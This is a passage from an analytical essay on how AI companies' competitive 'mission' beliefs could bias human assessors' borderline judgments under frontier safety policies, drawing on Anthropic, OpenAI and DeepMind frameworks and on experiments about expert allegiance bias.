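The strongest argument for the change is that the old policy could bias the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. If they found that it had, Anthropic might have had to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic justified the rewrite partly by saying this gave it an incentive not to declare thresholds crossed, which could have misled the public about the risk.

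Karnofsky described feeling enormous pressure, as Anthropic prepared for the later thresholds, to conclude that its models lacked the dangerous capabilities or that its safeguards would be good enough. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls, but he wished the pressure weren't there. His account is better evidence about risk determinations than Zarkesh's letter, because Karnofsky worked on the policy. But it does not show where the pressure came from. He thought declaring a threshold crossed could do great damage to the company and little discernible good for the public, so people who cared about Anthropic's revenue and people who cared about its mission would both have had reason to avoid declaring one.

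The old rule was especially awkward for an assessor who believed in the mission. If she found that the model had crossed the threshold and the company kept its promise, the careless rival would take the lead, so her technical finding would also decide the race. Under the new rule, she can report that the model is dangerous and leave the argument about rivals to the executives, who must make it openly. This makes it easier to separate the finding about the model from the decision about the race.

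Williams and Freund describe three options Anthropic had. It could keep its promise and pause, which it believed would mean falling behind and losing its ability to do safety research. It could keep the promise and use the exception for careless rivals when the time came, but that would reward it for arguing that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its reasoning. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to think the third option was best, because they saw honesty about constraints as better than a promise the company would not keep.

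Their preferred option weakens the incentive they warned about but does not remove it. Anthropic can still avoid the extra disclosures by judging the industry-wide risk to be less than high, and it can avoid the vote by judging that marginal risk played only a minor role. An honest answer now leads to some uncomfortable publicity and a meeting with the board and the LTBT instead of a pause, which should make honest answers more likely. But the same people still make these judgments, and the policy defines neither "high" nor "major role".

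Anthropic does not name anyone to decide whether marginal risk played a major role, but the RSO's duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". So the question probably falls to the RSO, together with a chief executive who has said that his company does much more good at the frontier. Either could get it wrong without being dishonest. Someone who takes it for granted that Anthropic should stay near the front may be so used to the belief that it doesn't feel like a reason. They may then look at the three reasons in the imaginary report and sincerely feel that the medical benefits would have been enough.

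Other people can object. At least 200 employees see the full report, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. An outside firm also checks about once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures. This check could show that a necessary vote never took place, but because the firm reviews procedure rather than substance, it may not be able to say much about whether a vote was necessary. In version 3.0, Anthropic also promised criticism from "separate internal reviewers". In later versions, it promises only to ask for comprehensive internal feedback, which could come from people close to the work. Any company that wants to limit its mission's influence on these decisions faces the question of whether outsiders should have to approve them.

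Williams and Freund also think the rewrite has a drawback. The promise to pause meant that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would do more damage to Anthropic's reputation, and an actual pause would have been a convincing sign of danger. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead won't have the same effect on the public. They worry less about this than others do, because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also suggest easy commitments that Anthropic could have added, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals, or a board vote before it releases any model above a certain capability level. Such a vote could be required without anyone first deciding how much the rivals mattered.

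### When Anthropic would hold back

An appendix to the RSP sets out how Anthropic will respond to competitors in three situations. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that can replace all of the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

- Anthropic has such a model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as necessary until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
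- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that strong argument. It will then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost. It will then make a significant effort to match the competitor's performance, but won't necessarily delay.

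The promises to delay cover the two easiest cases. If Anthropic is far ahead, it has time to wait, and if every rival is careful, waiting does not help a careless one. Most of the hard cases lie between these two. Suppose three companies are within a few months of each other, two of them are careful, and nobody knows much about the third. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and lacks strong evidence about every competitor.

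Amodei has said that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a clear lead is unlikely. The condition about careful rivals is open to the problem Zarkesh described, because Anthropic has a reason to keep distrusting its competitors. One unconvincing competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the promise. OpenAI's old promise to help a careful rival had a similar weakness.

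Karnofsky expected these commitments to have little effect, good or bad. He explained that Anthropic often cannot know what safeguards its competitors have, or even how capable their unreleased models are. If it promised to pause whenever it lacked evidence that others were careful, it could be forced into a damaging pause that nobody thought was a good idea. He regarded the appendix as a statement of intentions, though he hoped it would matter more if every company behaved the same way and proved it was taking precautions.

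In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause in any circumstances it thinks appropriate, and said this had always been true. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports the delay to the company's next model as a proactive step. The delay fits this freedom better than it fits any of the three commitments. It shows that Anthropic can hold back when the appendix does not clearly require it, but whether a company uses its freedom to pause depends on its leaders' beliefs about the race.

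### Other companies and the European Union

OpenAI added its own clause on rivals in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. Under its Preparedness Framework, if another developer has produced a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own required safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

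OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's approach in some ways. It applies only after a rival has acted, not when OpenAI fears what a rival might do, and it does not mention the company's mission. OpenAI also promises to stay more protective than the careless rival, a limit that Anthropic's procedure lacks. But if that rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could weaken its own a great deal and still be more protective. The test of overall risk would have to prevent that, and it is a judgment about marginal risk that OpenAI would make for itself. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the clause may change.

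Google DeepMind put the same idea more broadly in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It wrote that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless all relevant developers adopt them, and that these are best understood as recommendations to the industry. Whether Google DeepMind follows the framework may depend on whether other developers adopt similar measures. The company could therefore cite its rivals' conduct without first showing that one of them had released something dangerous. A year later, Anthropic followed similar logic when it separated its own plans from its advice to the industry, but it also took on more detailed duties to explain any decision that relies on that separation.

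The European Union treats other companies' models differently. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Under its safety and security chapter, a company should go ahead with a model only if it finds the serious risks from that model acceptable. This is close to the absolute standard that Anthropic gave up in its own policy.

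The Code does allow a developer to simplify some of its assessment if it can show that its model is at least as safe as another model whose risks are already known to be acceptable. The other model is then evidence that the new one is safe, whereas in a marginal risk analysis, a rival's dangerous model makes the new one look less harmful.

Anthropic has said it will use separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond the RSP. The company might therefore conclude under the RSP that a dangerous model adds little to the risk its rivals already pose, but still have to withhold the model under the Code.

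## How the belief could tilt a borderline determination

Under any company's policy, someone has to judge how dangerous a new model is before a clause about rivals can apply. The employee with three weeks left has to make that judgment from worrying results on written questions and mildly reassuring ones from a small practical trial. Her belief that a careless rival is close behind could affect what happens next, either openly or in a hidden way.

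On the open route, the belief leads her or an executive to write that two more months of testing would probably hand the lead to the rival, and that this is a reason to accept more risk. Colleagues can read and dispute that claim. On the hidden route, the belief makes the model look safer to her than the results warrant. She does not mention the rival in what she writes, and she may not realise that it influenced her.

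### From the threshold to the summary

She starts with the wording of the threshold. If it resembles Anthropic's, which a model meets if it can "significantly help" a novice, she has to decide how much help is significant, and compared with what. Her model helped slightly more than a search engine did, but it may have helped no more than the AI models anyone can already buy. If she chooses the second comparison, her finding about her own company's model will rest partly on an argument about its rivals.

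Companies also reword their thresholds. Between April and July 2026, Anthropic twice revised its threshold for automating AI research and once revised the one for novel biological and chemical weapons. The July change addressed a case in which AI tools make research dramatically faster but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays constant. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold, because it intended the threshold to catch runaway self-improvement, and steady progress might well stay steady. That reading is defensible, but it removes one way in which a model could have crossed the threshold.

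Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects frontier developers to keep changing thresholds, or finding other ways to ignore them, when a model technically crosses one in a way that seems harmless. He also expects a company to treat an obviously risky model as over the threshold even if it technically falls short. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have recently made good decisions about what to release, but warns that people rushing towards a release will produce rationalisations. An assessor who thinks delay is dangerous has an extra reason to find a crossing harmless.

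Next she chooses the tests and decides when to stop. Anthropic's first policy relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024 the company began requiring itself to make a positive case that a model is far enough from the threshold instead. It explained that tests fixed in advance might miss new risks or be too conservative, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve in advance. These are good reasons, but the new approach lets the people running the tests see some results before they decide whether to run more.

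Suppose a dangerous model has a one-in-five chance of giving a reassuring result in any round of testing. A team that stops at the first reassuring round, and runs at most three, will end on a reassuring result 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). This does no harm if the team reports and weighs every round, but it does if the team sets the worrying rounds aside as flawed. Some of them probably were flawed, since these tests are hard to build, but the team doesn't look for flaws in the reassuring round.

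The employee then has to interpret her results. She could truthfully write that the practical trial found no significant benefit from using the model, or that it was too small to rule out a large one. Selective perception might push her towards one of these statements. The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) lists it among the biases its members should watch for, and gives the example of an accountant who believes their team is happy at work and so hears all of the team's answers as more positive than they are.

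Ambiguous evidence matters more when a model outgrows its tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examines Anthropic's February 2026 argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of automating research and development. According to METR, Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, partly because it was so small and because earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence that included its own evaluations. It did not suggest that belief in the mission had caused these faults, and an honest analyst in a hurry could have made them. But Anthropic's finding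 depended on how a few people interpreted the opinions of 16 colleagues.

If the evidence remains inconclusive, the determination depends on the burden of proof. The employee can ask whether anyone has shown that the model is dangerous, or whether anyone has shown that it is safe. For a borderline model, the answer to both questions is no, so she can reach either finding without misstating any facts. In its advice to the industry, Anthropic puts the burden on the developer, who should make a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely, but someone still has to judge whether the argument is strong.

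Assessors can also lean towards caution. According to Mowshowitz, the arguments about misaligned models in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report supported a rating of "very low" risk, but the company chose "low" because it was uncertain. So commitment to staying at the frontier doesn't push every judgment in the same direction.

If the employee decides that the model may well have crossed the threshold, she then has to judge whether the company's filters are good enough to prevent misuse. Her colleagues attacked the filters for two weeks and found two ways around them, which engineers have since closed. The filters may now be strong, or the testers may have run out of time before finding other ways through. No filter is perfect, and Anthropic says it cannot make guarantees about attackers who keep adapting. Her belief about the rival makes it convenient to judge the filters by comparison with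 the rival's. She may be right that her company's are much better, but that doesn't tell her how often someone determined to make a weapon would get through.

The next step is weighing the benefits of release, where the mission can enter openly. Anthropic's August report, for example, has a section on the benefits of its operating as a frontier company. Such benefits are rarely quantified. Even for harms, Anthropic says it sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage and sometimes reasons informally when choosing which threats to prioritise. Informal reasoning is often the best anyone can do, but a benefit as large and vague as keeping a careful company in the lead can outweigh almost any risk if nobody asks how much of it depends on this particular release.

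Finally, she condenses a month of work into two pages for the executives, and caveats are the easiest thing to cut. Mowshowitz complains that at several points in the August report Anthropic essentially concedes his objections without changing its conclusions. Whoever writes a summary decides whether a concession on page 90 changes the conclusion on page one. An executive who shares her view of the rival has little reason to ask what she left out.

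### Counting the mission twice

A simple decision rule shows how the two routes combine. Let p be the probability, after all the tests, that the model is dangerous with its current safeguards. Let D be the cost of wrongly holding back a model that was safe enough, and L the cost of wrongly proceeding with a dangerous one. Proceeding has an expected cost of p × L, and holding back has an expected cost of (1 − p) × D. Proceeding is the better choice when its expected cost is lower, which works out as

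p < D / (D + L).

The numbers here are illustrative and do not estimate any real model's danger. Suppose L is 100 and D is 1, counting only the ordinary harms of delay, such as lost revenue and customers who have to wait. The company should then proceed only if p is below 1/101, or about 1.0%. If the company also counts the harm of letting a careless rival lead, and D rises to 5, the limit becomes 5/105, or about 4.8%. Here the belief affects the decision openly, and anyone who thinks 5 is too high can dispute it.

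The hidden route changes p. Before the tests, the employee puts the odds of danger at 1 to 50, or about 2%. The test results are four times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one, a likelihood ratio of 4. Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 4 to 50, so p is 4/54, or 7.4%. But suppose she tells herself that written questions reveal little about real laboratory work and that the volunteers were unusually able, and she discounts the ratio to 2. The odds are then 2 to 50, and p is 2/52, or 3.8%.

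| | Ordinary costs of delay (D = 1), limit 1.0% | Mission added (D = 5), limit 4.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence at full strength, p = 7.4% | Hold back | Hold back |
| Evidence discounted, p = 3.8% | Hold back | Proceed |

Neither giving more weight to the harm of delay nor discounting the evidence leads to the model's release by itself, but the two together do. The odds of danger were initially 4 to 50, eight times the release limit of 1 to 100. Adding the mission raised the limit fivefold and discounting the evidence halved the odds, and these two changes multiply to a factor of ten. Once D is 5, any likelihood ratio below 2.5 leads to a release.

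The mission has been counted twice, as a cost of delay and again as a reason to doubt the evidence. This leads to the wrong decision even for someone who accepts that the rival's lead would be that costly. With D at 5 and the evidence at full strength, proceeding has an expected cost of 7.4 and holding back one of 4.6. The executives, however, see a 3.8% chance of danger, which is below the 4.8% limit. Nobody has lied to them, and the honest paragraph they see about the rival may reassure them that the mission has already been taken into account.

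Discounting the ratio can be reasonable, because written tests often overstate what a model can help people do. If 2 is the correct ratio, releasing the model is the right decision with D at 5. The discount is biased if she would not have made it without the rival in mind. The halving here is only an assumption, and experiments would have to measure how much committed experts discount evidence in practice.

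The same convictions could also make her more careful. People usually accept the mission rationale because they fear what AI could do, and that fear should raise L as well as D. If she thought a dangerous release would be twice as bad, with L at 200 and D still at 5, the limit would fall to 2.4%, and she would hold the model back even after discounting the evidence. An assessor who mainly fears her own company's model might be stricter than a colleague with no views on AI risk. Her convictions become a danger when she mostly pictures the rival causing the catastrophe.

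### When counting rivals is rational

Defenders of the mission rationale can reply that it is not irrational to include rivals in D. If a delay would let a careless company lead, the resulting harm is a consequence of the delay, and leaving it out would be a mistake. A company that set D at zero would never release anything, because the limit would also be zero. This reply is correct for the open route, where the issue is whether the company can justify its value for D.

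The earlier calculation, in which a single delay added 0.08 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, gives one way to check this. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model creates a 2% chance of catastrophe. Then L = 100 represents two percentage points, and each unit represents 0.02 points. The risk added by the delay equals four units, and adding one for the ordinary costs gives D = 5.

That figure is based on a 10% risk of catastrophe if a rival leads. If the rival's risk is only 7%, D is 2 and the limit is 2.0%. If it is 20%, D is 15 and the limit is 13.0%, so the company could release the model without discounting the evidence. An assessor who holds the mission rationale could therefore accept the 7.4% figure in full and recommend a release without any bias in how she read the tests. But she would have to defend the 20% and explain why this delay would lose the company that much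 of its lead, not just say that the world needs a careful company at the front.

She can check herself by imagining that the rival has just cancelled its model. Her estimate of D should fall, because a delay would no longer give the rival the lead, but her estimate of p should stay the same, because her own company's model hasn't changed. If the results of the written questions now look more worrying to her, the rival was affecting how she read them.

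Facts about rivals can still be evidence about p. If a competitor has sold a very similar model for a year and nobody has found signs of serious misuse, that is a reason to think her company's model is less dangerous. An assessor who did not care which company led would draw the same conclusion. But her wish for one company to lead should not affect p.

Even if p is kept clean, people can still reason badly about D. In *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), Richard Ngo, who worked as a researcher at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, argues that this happened repeatedly at AI companies. A claim about the good someone does "on the margin" depends on what would have happened without them, and there are many possible stories about that. People who stand to gain from one of those stories, or who badly want their work to matter, can easily settle on the one that suits them. Ngo writes that this produced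 "extremely motivated reasoning about counterfactuals" inside the companies.

One of his examples is the "overhang" argument, which held that rapid progress now would use up the easy improvements and make later progress slower and safer. Ngo remembers Sam Altman arguing, in 2022 or 2023, that faster progress on algorithms would ease a build-up of unused computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would have made such a build-up worse. Altman wanted to go faster in both cases, even though the second plan undercut his earlier reason. A company could check its own decisions for the same pattern. If its reasons for not delaying change from year to year and it never finds a reason to delay, its value for D probably comes from the conclusion it wants.

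Ngo writes about how researchers justified work that made AI more capable. He does not discuss findings about whether particular models are dangerous, so his argument applies more directly to D than to p. He relies partly on memory and on his own reading of other people's motives, and he has retracted one criticism of Amodei after seeing further evidence. He allows that some of the arguments may have been reasonable at the time. But he worked at both companies, and he says he too took Altman's claims at face value for too long.

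His advice is to treat an argument about marginal impact like an investor's promise to ride a market bubble and sell just before it bursts. Success depends on predicting what many other people will do while they try to predict you. On that view, an assessor should distrust even a carefully worked value for D. This seems too strict for a company that has to decide either way, since declining to estimate D amounts to choosing a value without saying so. But the difficulty of prediction is a good reason to give a range. If the rival's risk is anywhere from 7% to 20%, the limit runs from 2.0% to 13.0%, and an executive who sees that range will know that the decision depends on an opinion about a competitor.

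People who want AI development to slow down can also inflate p or ignore D for the sake of their cause. An assessor who joined the company hoping to stop it would judge a borderline case as poorly as one desperate for it to win. But frontier developers employ far more people of the second kind.

### When the colleagues already agree

A colleague who thought differently might notice that the employee was discounting the evidence. Whether the employee has such a colleague depends on who joins the company and who leaves.

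In an imaginary company, 60 of 100 people believe the mission rationale. Each year a tenth of the believers and a quarter of the doubters leave, and four out of five of their replacements are believers. After three years there are 76 believers, and the number eventually settles at about 91, even though nobody changes their mind. Real companies do not publish figures like these. Zarkesh says few people leave Anthropic, so the effect there probably comes more from hiring than from departures.

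The loss of doubters matters because agreement is good evidence only when people could have disagreed. Suppose that each of five assessors has a 30% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their mistakes are independent, all five will clear it about once in 400 times, so a unanimous finding is strong evidence. If their mistakes all come from one shared assumption, all five will clear it 30% of the time, and the other four opinions add nothing to the first. An executive who hears only that the whole team agrees cannot tell whether their judgments were independent.

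People who have doubts may also keep quiet about them or talk themselves out of them. Ngo found that he had once downvoted an online post criticising the AI companies, and thinks he did it because he was scared that such criticism would alienate OpenAI. He blames a wider habit, among people who worked on AI safety, of giving powerful figures the benefit of the doubt. A commenter on his essay adds that most people in this position come to believe that the rewarding choice is harmless or even helpful, rather than knowingly trading safety for money or status. The commenter says intelligence doesn't prevent this, because clever people are better at justifying their choices.

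Ngo also claimed that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over the company's move towards pushing the frontier, and he took this as a sign of "frog-boiling", in which people accept a large change because it comes gradually. The lack of public resignations could also mean that most staff agreed with the change, or that some who disagreed left without saying why. Zarkesh has since criticised the same shift in his letter, though he wrote it after leaving.

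Some of this selection works in favour of safety. A company that attracts people who worry about catastrophe will have assessors who look harder for danger than those at an ordinary software company, and Ngo himself thinks that AI safety researchers consider their effect on the world more earnestly than any other group of comparable size. Such a team may be very good at imagining how a model could go wrong. But it is less likely to include someone who questions whether the rival is so careless or whether losing two months would matter, so it could examine claims about the race less critically than it examines the model.

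The size of the effect also depends on the few people involved in the assessment. Most people at a company of several thousand might believe in the mission rationale while half the assessment team doubts it. Whether one of the four colleagues who read the employee's draft is willing to ask why she halved the weight of the evidence matters more for her finding than how common the belief is across the company.

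### From one model to the next

A company seldom assesses a model from scratch. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic explained that when models improve gradually, evidence about one generation can partly inform expectations about the next. It judged Claude Opus 4.6 similar enough to Opus 4.5 that experience with the older model was a useful guide. Opus 4.5 and earlier models also ran or scored some of the tests of Opus 4.6. Anthropic trusted them mainly because people had spent dozens of hours checking their work, and partly because Opus 4.5 had behaved as expected once it was in use.

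Starting from the odds that the previous team recorded is a sensible use of experience, but it also passes on that team's errors. Suppose that every team does this, that the odds of danger start at 1 to 50, and that a fair reading of the evidence on each new model would multiply them by 1.5. The assessors discount that factor by a fifth, so they multiply by 1.2 instead. The limit stays at 4.8%.

| Model | Probability of danger, read fairly | Probability of danger, with the discount |
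|---|---|---|
| First | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| Second | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| Third | 6.3% | 3.3% |
| Fourth | 9.2% | 4.0% |
| Fifth | 13.2% | 4.7% |

On a fair reading, the company would release two models and hold back the third, but with the discount it releases all five. By the fifth model, the recorded odds are about a third of what they should be. No single team discounted the evidence by more than a fifth, so a reviewer who looked at any one assessment would find little to object to.

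Real errors may not build up so neatly. Different teams might discount different things, or one team's excess caution might offset another's errors. Experience with a released model can also correct a mistake, but it does so slowly for the worst dangers. If only 2% of dangerous models cause a catastrophe after release, a year without one is very weak evidence that a model is safe. Smaller incidents, users' complaints and outside researchers' findings are more useful because there are more of them. Anthropic cited evidence of this kind in February, when it reported that its earlier models' behavior after release had not differed from their behavior in testing in major, safety-relevant ways.

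As models become more capable, assessors also have to rely more on their own judgment. In August, according to an article on the trading site Webull, Anthropic said that its most concrete tests of automated research had begun to "saturate", meaning that they no longer captured improvements in its models. The company lowered its confidence in its assessment but still rated the risk as low, partly because it did not think its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. That rating may well be right, but if assessors have interpreted the other evidence too favorably, they can no longer discover the mistake from a test that every new model passes.

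## Experiments on how taking a side changes expert judgment

The employee in the story halved the weight of a worrying test result, but that figure was only an assumption. Researchers have measured similar biases in other professions by giving people the same evidence, putting them on different sides and comparing their conclusions. Others have compared clinical trials run by believers in a treatment with trials run by people who had no attachment to it.

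### Forensic experts

In the United States, either the prosecution or the defence can hire a psychologist to assess how dangerous an offender is. In real cases in Texas, opposing experts have given scores that favour the side that hired them, but this might only be because lawyers pick experts who already lean their way. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and two colleagues tested the effect of being hired by one side by assigning each expert to a side themselves.

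Researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two standard tests if they would return to score some case files for a fee. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 people from 15 states signed up and 108 returned. A retired lawyer spoke to them for 15 minutes, telling half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence. They all then scored files on the same three sex offenders, and some scored a fourth. Only four people guessed that the job was a deception.

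One of the tests was the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, where 30 is the usual cutoff for psychopathy. For each of the three main offenders, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. The researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial might. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher. Ordinary measurement error would produce a gap that large in fewer than 3% of pairs.

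The largest effect across the offenders and tests was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would then give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% without bias. The effect was weaker on the second test, the Static-99R, which is more structured and requires less subjective judgment, according to Palo Alto University's *What should forensic psychologists know about PCL-R training*. Deciding whether a model "significantly helps" a novice leaves at least as much to judgment as the PCL-R does.

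The experts' experience, specialty and attitudes towards sex offenders did not predict their bias. When Murrie and Boccaccini sent them the results and asked who was most vulnerable to bias, the experts named people unlike themselves. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that not everybody in the experiment was biased. The experiment had no neutral group, so the gap between the two sides could have come from one side or from both.

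A more recent experiment found much less evidence that taking a side changes expert judgment. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 people with training in the field, many of them students, a summary of a German child abuse case and asked them to rate the accusation's credibility. Each also received a letter and notes of a phone call from the court, the defence or the accessory prosecution, through which an alleged victim takes part in a German trial. The three groups' ratings did not differ significantly.

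The participants did differ in which evidence they listed as most convincing. Those on the defence side picked more evidence against the accusation than those on the alleged victim's side, by a barely significant 0.19 on a scale from −1 to +1. Some of this difference may have had little to do with loyalty, because the defence group had heard only the defence's arguments. The study was also better suited to finding medium-sized effects than small ones. Otzipka and Volbert add that one earlier team had induced bias with letters from opposing sides, but a second team using the same materials had failed to do so.

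If the bias works this way, it could affect the reasons in a report while leaving the final rating almost unchanged. Someone checking only the ratings an AI company gives its models would miss it.

The effect also seems to depend on how clear the evidence is. A study of experts in child witness cases, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, concluded that allegiance may be more likely when the evidence is not blatantly flawed. Otzipka and Volbert describe the same research as finding bias particularly in ambiguous situations. An AI company should therefore expect the most bias in borderline determinations, which are ambiguous by definition.

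### Auditors and company valuations

The accountants' code treats advocacy as a threat to objectivity. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether auditors' judgments favour whoever employs them. The first experiment used 139 auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. The researchers told half of them that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor considering an investment in it.

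The company's auditors approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for auditors working for the investor. The gap is about 0.37 standard deviations, calculated from the averages and spreads in the paper. The company's auditors also valued the disputed items more favourably, but that difference was not statistically significant. Age and years of experience had no effect on either result.

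An eight-point gap is modest, but the manipulation was very weak. The auditors never met a client and did not have to justify their answers to anyone. They also had reasons to guard against bias. All of them had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after its conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". Like the forensic experiment, though, this experiment does not show which group was closer to the truth.

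The second experiment had a benchmark, although its participants were members of the public. The researchers divided 112 people into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for either side, who all read the same information about a company for sale. The agents first advised their clients, then gave the researchers a private valuation, which they knew should be as impartial as possible. They earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the $14 million that a panel of eight accounting and finance professors had settled on.

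The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. When asked how much their role had swayed them, the sellers' agents guessed that it had raised their figure by $0.89 million, and the buyers' agents that it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. These guesses account for about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap, so the agents knew they were biased but badly underestimated by how much.

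The researchers also varied the agents' pay. Some earned a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some could hope for future business from the client. Pay did not significantly change the private valuations, and even the agents on a fixed fee favoured their clients. With only 56 agents spread over six combinations of role and pay, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. But the fixed-fee result suggests that taking a side can bias people who have nothing to gain from that side's success.

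In a third experiment, all agents received the same pay. Some never met their clients, and others spent a few minutes chatting with them about their home towns and hobbies. The two sides' private valuations were still $5.2 million apart, and how well agents knew their clients made no significant difference.

Moore and colleagues suggest why money mattered so little. Someone who argued for a client because of the pay can attribute the argument to the pay and put it aside afterwards. Someone without that excuse may come to believe the argument, to resolve the inconsistency between what they argued and what they believed. Moore and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is right, people find it harder to put aside a position they argued from conviction than one they argued for a bonus.

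### Tax advisers and the search for evidence

Tax advisers must look for evidence as well as weigh it. A client who wants a deduction hopes the adviser will find court decisions that allow it. In 1999, Bryan Cloyd and Brian Spilker studied how clients' preferences affect this search. In a summary of earlier research, Kadous, Magro and Spilker (2008) write in *Do effects of client preference on accounting professionals' information search* that a client's preferences influence tax and audit professionals both directly and through the information they look for.

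Cloyd, Spilker and Wood (2012), in *The Effects of Supervisory Advice on Tax Professionals' Information Search Behaviors*, gave 83 experienced tax professionals a research task and varied which tax position the client preferred and what a supervisor initially believed. Professionals who searched more one-sidedly rated the support for the client's position as stronger, and those who rated the support as stronger recommended the position more strongly. The results mostly matched the researchers' predictions when the client had made a loss, but not when the client had made a gain.

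*The Role Of Client Advocacy In The Development Of Tax Professionals' Advice* describes earlier results on the advocate's role, including Cloyd and Spilker's, as mixed, and suggests that advocacy depends partly on the client and context. So the tax research makes it plausible that experts' preferences affect what they search for and, through that, what they recommend, but it doesn't show that this always happens. Preferences could influence an AI company's assessor in the same way when she decides which test to run next or which past incidents to look up.

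### Researchers with a favourite therapy

Auditors and forensic experts work for clients, but many psychotherapy researchers sincerely believe that the treatment they are testing helps patients, which makes them a closer parallel to people who hold the mission rationale. Psychologists call this belief researcher allegiance. Studies of it usually rate how attached each trial's researchers were to a therapy, then check whether that therapy did better in trials run by people who favored it.

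Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013), in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, combined 30 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.262 between researchers' allegiance to a therapy and their results. The correlation is substantial, corresponding to about 7% of the variance in outcomes, and it held across different treatments and groups of patients. This and other later estimates are far lower than the often repeated 1999 figure of 69%, which Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues (2016) cite.

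The correlation also tended to be larger when the researchers doing the analysis believed in allegiance bias, according to the blog post *allegiance effects* (2016). If their belief inflated their estimates, the true correlation is probably below 0.262, although the inflation would itself be an example of allegiance bias.

Researchers may become attached to a therapy because it really is better, so a correlation between their allegiance and their results does not show that belief causes the results. To test this explanation, Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012), in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, looked only at comparisons between therapies that work equally well, namely different versions of trauma-focused therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder. If allegiance merely reflected real differences, it should not have predicted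 the results of these comparisons. Across 29 comparisons, it explained 12% of the variance in results.

That result makes bias more likely, but there is another possible explanation. Researchers who believe in a therapy may train their therapists better and deliver it with more care, so their patients really recover more often. The trial's results would then be accurate, but they would mislead other clinics about what to expect.

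Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*, examined 240 randomised trials from 30 meta-analyses. They compared trials with and without an author attached to the therapy being tested, using the odds ratio, which measures how much a treatment changes the odds of a good outcome. The odds ratio was 1.31 times as high in trials with an attached author (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). For example, if 30% of patients recover without the therapy, and a trial by neutral researchers finds that 46% recover with it (an odds ratio of 2), an average trial by its supporters would find that about 53% do.

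The difference varied a lot across the meta-analyses. Supporters' trials had larger effects in 18 of the 30 and smaller effects in 12. For cognitive behavioural therapy, by far the most common treatment, there was almost no difference. The difference also disappeared in trials that checked whether therapists had delivered the treatment as planned, where the ratio was 0.99, compared with 1.54 in trials that did not check. The uncertainty ranges for these two ratios overlap heavily, so the apparent benefit of checking may be partly due to chance.

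The effect was strongest, at 2.39, when an author had both developed the therapy and supervised or trained the therapists, although the uncertainty was large again. These people have a reputation to protect as well as a belief, and Dragioti and colleagues counted authors as attached mainly because they had such roles. The comparison with AI safety staff therefore applies more closely to an engineer rating a safeguard they built than to an assessor who believes in the company's strategy but didn't help design the safeguard.

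### White hat bias

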